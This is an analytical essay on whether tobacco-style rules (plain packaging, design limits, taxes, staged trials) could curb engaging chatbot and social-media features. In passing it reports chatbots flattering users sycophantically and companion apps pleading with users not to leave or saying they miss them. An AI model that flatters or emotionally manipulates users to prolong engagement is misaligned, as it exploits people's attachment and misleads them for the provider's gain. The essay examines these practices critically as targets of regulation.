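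Engagement features are more like a cigarette's ingredients than its logo. Moses compares Meta's features to tobacco companies' adjustment of nicotine to make cigarettes more addictive. Tobacco researchers increasingly study the product as well as the pack. In *Availability, appeal, and addictiveness by design*, Maddox, Freeman and colleagues (2026) argue that companies design modern nicotine products, especially vapes, to attract young people and make them dependent. If an AI product's flattery is more like menthol than a logo, studies of plain packs test the wrong kind of policy. Australia's new limits on additives would be a closer precedent, but they have only applied to all tobacco on sale since July 2025.

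However, researchers can test the second premise directly, without relying on a resemblance to tobacco, by removing a feature from an app and measuring the effect. Switching off autoplay cut Netflix viewing by 21 minutes a day, and a chronological feed cut time on Facebook by about a fifth. For feeds and video, this evidence is better than any analogy with tobacco. The evidence for chatbots is much thinner. A less engaging voice reduced daily use by 36 seconds among people told to chat every day, and the most effective reply to a goodbye kept people for only 82 extra seconds.

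### What users lose along with the feature

Plain packaging changed only the look of the pack, whereas restricting a chatbot's memory or warmth would change the product itself. Without memory, a student would have to explain the same essay every evening, and someone with a long illness would have to list their medicines in every conversation.

| Feature removed | What users lose | Closest tobacco counterpart |
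|---|---|---|
| pleas and hints at goodbye | almost nothing | logo |
| flattery | pleasant but unreliable reassurance | names such as "smooth" that suggest a milder cigarette |
| autoplay | a few seconds' convenience | none |
| warmth | comfort | menthol |
| memory | practical help, and warning signs from earlier conversations | none |

Plain packaging is a fair precedent for banning chatbots from pleading with users to stay when they say goodbye, but a poor one for removing chatbots' memory. Flattery is more like the logo on a cigarette pack than like memory, because in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues it made a chatbot more popular but did not make its advice seem more useful.

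A rule that only turns memory off by default is less restrictive, because people who want the feature can turn it on. But the rule protects only those who leave memory off, and someone who is becoming attached to an AI companion has a strong reason to turn it on.

### Whose use falls

Smoking kills nearly two-thirds of long-term users, according to ASH's *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* (2026), so reducing it is beneficial almost regardless of who smokes less. Ambrose argues that the comparison fails here because tobacco is "always harmful to children, regardless of brand or flavor", while chatbots differ from one another. Ambrose calls treating them all alike "at best, sloppy reasoning and, at worst, a misleading argument".

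Some users would lose important support if chatbots became less appealing. Ambrose cites research in which one in eight American adolescents used chatbots for mental health advice. Much of the country's rural population has too few mental health professionals. Even Bernstein, who wants strict regulation, cites a study in which 3% of participants said that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. This finding is self-reported, but a regulator would still have to consider it.

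An invented example shows why it matters who cuts down. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, and each user's benefit or harm falls in proportion to their use. At present, 900 users each get one point of benefit and the other 100 each suffer ten points of harm, so the total benefit is 900 points and the total harm is 1,000.

| Effect of the rule on use | Benefit lost | Harm avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
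| everyone cuts down by 10% | 90 | 100 | +10 |
| users who benefit cut down by 10%, those harmed by 2% | 90 | 20 | −70 |
| users who benefit cut down by 2%, those harmed by 10% | 18 | 100 | +82 |

In the first two cases, total use falls by a similar amount, but one rule helps slightly and the other does harm. Nobody knows which case is most realistic. Daily smokers reacted less to pack design than other people did, which suggests casual users might be the first to leave a duller chatbot. In the trial by Allcott and colleagues, however, the people who gained most from using social media less were those who had wanted to cut down.

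The best reply to Ambrose is that a design rule can reduce harm without reducing use. Plain packaging can improve health only if people smoke less or never start, because the pack itself does no damage, but a chatbot feature can do harm directly. Ibrahim and colleagues gave everyone with a chatbot the same number of conversations, and those with the sycophantic version still ended up slightly less satisfied with other people. The case for a rule against flattery does not need the third premise. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services also traces the risks of chatbots to their underlying technology and design features, although it found little scientific evidence on minors.

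Under Bernstein's proposal, a company would have to show before launch that its companion does not encourage excessive use or displace human relationships, so gaps in the evidence would count against the company rather than the regulator. The proposal is coherent, but it would need an agreed measure of excessive use. Too strict a standard would keep useful products from reaching people. If the standard were too lax, approval would reassure parents without good reason.

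### Checking a pack and checking a model

An inspector can see within seconds whether a cigarette pack is legal, and every pack from the same production run will look the same. A chatbot is harder to inspect because it can give different answers to the same message. For example, its reply to a user's goodbye may be polite nine times and a plea to stay the tenth time.

A regulator can still measure how often an app replies manipulatively when users say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues said goodbye to Flourish 200 times and got no manipulative replies, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. On an app where people say goodbye a million times a day, that would be 15,000 manipulative replies a day. About 3,000 tests without a manipulative reply would bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, and software can run them at little expense.

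The law would have to allow a small failure rate, since no provider can prevent every forbidden sentence. Setting a maximum rate, measured by a published test, would bring the law closer to the precision of the packaging law.

Test results also go out of date. An annual audit could easily have missed OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, which lasted only days. Regulators would need to repeat the test after each significant update, using accounts that the company cannot distinguish from ordinary ones. The tests would also have to cover long relationships, because a remark that is harmless in a first conversation may not be harmless after six months.

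Some of the proposed rules cover things nobody yet knows how to test. The British government plans to restrict "intimate functionalities" in general chatbots for under-18s, but McStay points out that nobody has defined the term. The European proposal forbids designs likely to create emotional dependence, and Roeingh observes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. A company could not tell whether it complied with such a rule by examining its product alone, and would have to follow children of different ages for months.

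Australia avoided much of this difficulty by listing what a pack could carry and banning nearly everything else. Companies found substitutes mainly where the law left them free to choose, as with variant names and pack sizes. Legislators could write similar lists for a few moments in a chatbot's use, for example by allowing only one short farewell in response to a goodbye, or only notifications that are reminders the user has requested. They could not write such a list for a whole conversation, because a chatbot has to talk about almost anything. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for goodbyes, notifications, autoplay and default settings, but weak for warmth and emotional dependence.

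### Where design rules could do more than plain packs

Plain packaging has no further effect once a smoker lights a cigarette, whereas a design rule can affect every minute of use, including the moment when someone tries to stop. A design rule could also do more for people who are already dependent, because it changes the product itself, for example by stopping an AI companion from pleading and flattering. Plain packaging leaves the nicotine in cigarettes unchanged.

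Software companies can also change every copy at once, with no old stock to clear. In principle, legislators could correct a mistake just as quickly, whereas Australia took more than a decade to tighten its rules on tobacco product names.

Speed also helps companies replace design features they can no longer use. A chatbot company can try twenty substitutes on different groups of users and know within a week which of them brings people back, whereas a tobacco company that wanted to replace a lost logo had to design a new product, ship it and wait for sales figures.

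### What a tax would act on

Many AI products are free, so a government that wanted to copy the tobacco tax would have to tax something other than the price, such as advertising revenue, the number of users, the amount of text a model processes or the time people spend using the product.

Most proposals so far concern advertising. In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson proposed in 2024 that the United States tax digital advertising revenue at 50% once a company earns more than $500 million a year from it. Subscriptions would be exempt. They argue that society is "locked into a bad equilibrium", as it was when 45% of American adults smoked. They want the tax to change how companies make money rather than to raise revenue.

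Such a tax would lower the value of an extra hour of attention. With invented figures for a free video feed and a free chatbot that both carry advertisements, it might work like this:

| Cents per extra hour of use | Video feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of computing | 1 | 6 |
| Profit without the tax | 9 | 4 |
| Profit with a 50% tax on revenue | 4 | −1 |

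A tax on advertising revenue could shorten chatbot sessions more than it shortens scrolling, as long as computing remains a large part of a chatbot's cost. A feed would still make money from each extra hour after the tax, so its owner would still want people to keep scrolling, while a chatbot would lose money on that hour and its owner would have a reason to let people leave.

The company could also switch to subscriptions, as Acemoglu and Johnson hope. A subscriber who chats for longer costs more to serve but pays no more, so the company has less reason to prolong each conversation. But it still needs subscribers to renew. Someone who feels that an AI companion needs them is unlikely to cancel, so the tax could lead the company to encourage attachment instead of longer sessions.

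A subscription would also charge users for the first time, and casual users would probably be the first to leave. Strongly attached users might pay, as many low-income smokers kept paying for cigarettes. Ambrose, who opposes bans on targeted advertising, warns that losing this revenue would mean fewer free services, which would hurt poorer households most. Brookings' *What is a digital ad tax?* warns that platforms might respond to such a tax by keeping their business model and charging advertisers more, so a local restaurant could end up paying it.

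The economist Paul Romer had earlier proposed a tax that rises steeply with a company's size. Brookings gives an estimate that a company with $60 billion in advertising revenue would owe about $22 billion, but would save $12 billion by splitting in two. Splitting might increase competition, but two smaller companies that depend on advertising would still want as much of people's attention as they could get.

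### The taxes that American states have tried

The taxes that governments have introduced are much lower than the economists' proposals. Maryland's tax on digital advertising, the first in the United States, ranged from 2.5% to 10% of revenue, and Utah's bill, as introduced, set a rate of 4.7%, according to Deseret News (2026). By contrast, excise makes up half to three-quarters of the price of an Australian cigarette. Maryland collected about $93 million in 2022, but a 10% tax still leaves a company with 90% of what it earns from each extra hour of use.

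In August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court struck down the state's digital advertising tax. Alston & Bird (2026) report that the court found the tax discriminatory under the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law against taxing online business more heavily than its offline equivalents. The court also objected to basing the rates on a company's worldwide revenue rather than its activity in Maryland. TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026) describes similar laws in Illinois, Utah and Washington as now vulnerable, though higher courts may disagree with the ruling. A flat rate might meet the objection about worldwide revenue, but a tax on digital advertising alone would still face the objection about discrimination.

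A California bill to tax advertising on social media and spend the money on young people's mental health stalled in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Proposed Digital Ad Tax on Social Media Stalls in California* (2026).

Illinois has also adopted a monthly fee on social media platforms, which starts in January 2027 and depends on how many users they have in the state. According to KPMG (2026), the largest platforms will pay 50 cents a month for each user above one million. On that scale, a platform with five million users would owe about $2.2 million a month. The fee does not depend on how long each person uses the platform, so it gives the company no reason to shorten anyone's use. By comparison, the charge of $1.09 an hour that Allcott and colleagues calculated would come to about $33 a month for someone who uses a platform for an hour a day.

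The Illinois fee also applies only to platforms where people mainly interact with other users' material, which seems to leave out chatbots. NetChoice sued in September to overturn this fee and the state's advertising tax, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Sues To Strike Down Illinois Taxes On Targeted Ads, Social Platforms* (2026).

Other proposals would tax AI itself, usually to make up for lost jobs. One idea is a tax on each token, the small piece of text that a language model reads or writes. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin questions whether a government could identify a token for tax purposes. A token tax would also be a poor way to target emotional dependence, because a program that checks a company's accounts can process far more text in an hour than a lonely person reads and writes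 in an evening.

### Open-weight and foreign models

Australian smokers could avoid the tobacco tax by buying illegal packs, and AI users could similarly avoid a tax or design rule by switching models. A foreign website may ignore the law. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model without going through a company. Kirk and colleagues made such a model extremely warm for their trial, and people with the right skills could do the same at home without a regulator seeing it.

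How many people would switch depends on what they would lose under the law. A tax on advertising leaves a free chatbot free, so its users would gain little by switching. A charge on users would create a price gap, as the tobacco excise did. A design rule creates a difference in appeal, which would matter most to the people most attached to the forbidden feature, who are often the people the rule is meant to protect.

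Smuggled cigarettes have to cross a border, where officials can seize some of them. A government cannot seize every copy of a model, but it can pressure app stores, payment companies and businesses that rent out computing power. Most people would probably not run a model themselves, and many of the Chinese users who tried to rebuild their AI companions lacked the equipment or the skill. As running a model becomes easier, rules that work through companies will reach fewer of the most determined users.

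### How many people a trial would need

A company could test a design rule on some of its users before a law applied it to everyone. The number of users needed depends mainly on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. The effect of such a rule can be small. For example, Chipty estimated that the 2012 packaging changes reduced smoking prevalence from 17.77% to 17.21%.

Suppose that the outcome is the share of chatbot users who are emotionally dependent, and that a rule lowers it by the same amount. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rule does nothing. The number needed in each group is then:

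n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares without and with the rule, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. With the figures filled in:

n = 7.84 × (0.1461 + 0.1425) ÷ 0.0056² ≈ 72,000

The trial would need about 144,000 people in total. If only 5% of users were dependent and the rule reduced that share by the same proportion, the trial would need almost 300,000 people in each group.

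Two surveys the size of Australia's main household survey, with about 24,000 respondents each, would have only about a 37% chance of detecting a fall in smoking like the one Chipty estimated. The Roy Morgan survey was large enough, with roughly 150,000 responses in the 34 months after plain packaging began, but only random assignment could have shown how many people would have smoked without it. Australia could not assign packs at random, but a platform with 100 million users could randomly assign designs to 144,000 of them by changing its software.

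A platform could also test several features at once by randomly switching memory, flattery and notifications on or off independently, which would create eight versions of the chatbot. The same 144,000 people would be enough to test each feature, because everyone would contribute to all three comparisons. The trial would need about four times as many people to find out whether one feature matters more when another is present.

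Large trials could detect some rare harms. If one user in 10,000 came to serious harm and a rule halved that risk, a trial would need roughly 470,000 people in each group to detect the difference. But a company's records do not show what happens to people after they close the app, so researchers would have to link trial data to health records, with strong privacy protection.

Measuring well-being is harder than measuring use because people have to answer questions. If one in ten replies, researchers must invite 720,000 people to get 72,000 answers. The result will also be misleading if unhappy users of one version are less likely to reply than unhappy users of another.

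Small trials are still useful. The British government announced in March 2026 that it would try out social media bans, curfews and time limits in the homes of 300 teenagers, according to Lewis Silkin's *The move to combat addictive design features signals increased liability* (2026). Even if it used only two groups of 150, the smallest difference in well-being such a trial could reliably detect would be about 0.32 standard deviations, three times the effect on loneliness of two weeks without AI assistants, so it would probably miss a modest benefit. But researchers who visit homes can learn about sleep, arguments and borrowed phones, which no platform records.

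### Introducing a rule in stages

Ambrose warns that policymakers could lose the benefits of chatbots by "acting too hastily" without enough data. ASH draws the opposite lesson from tobacco, that "waiting for industries to regulate themselves rarely works". A staged introduction would let a government act while it collects the data.

Suppose a law gives chatbot companies a year to stop sending notifications that say a companion misses the user. The regulator could randomly divide accounts into three groups and apply the rule to the first in January, the second in May and the third in September, so everyone would have the protection by the end of the year. It could compare the first group with the other two from January to April, and the first two groups with the third from May to August. Australia could at best have staggered plain packs across its eight states and mainland territories, and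 smokers could have carried branded packs over the borders.

This method suits chatbots better than social media, because most people talk to a chatbot alone and changing one account has little effect on others.

Staging the rule makes the last group wait eight months longer than the first. That delay is reasonable for a rule whose benefit is in doubt, but not for one that stops a chatbot from encouraging suicide. The comparison also ends once the rule covers everyone, so it cannot detect effects that take years to appear. A company that opposes the rule could make the restricted version clumsy on purpose and then report that users hate it, so the regulator would have to check that the versions differ only in the feature under test.

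### Access to company data

Claims Journal points out that the companies already hold the data needed to identify which features encourage addiction. So far they have mostly decided who sees it. For example, TikTok's test of its time limit became public only through a lawsuit.

A law could make the trial a condition of the staged introduction. The regulator would choose the outcomes to measure before the trial began, and independent researchers would publish the results without requiring the company's permission. They would rarely need to read private conversations, because the company could usually supply the number of people in each group, how long and how often they used the chatbot, and how many had left.

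Those figures would not show whether someone who left had gone back to their friends or moved to a more affectionate rival app. Researchers would have to ask some participants to install software that records their use of other apps, as Allcott and colleagues did, and to report how much time they spend with other people. Those who agreed might differ from those who refused, but without their data researchers could count a switch to a rival app as a success.
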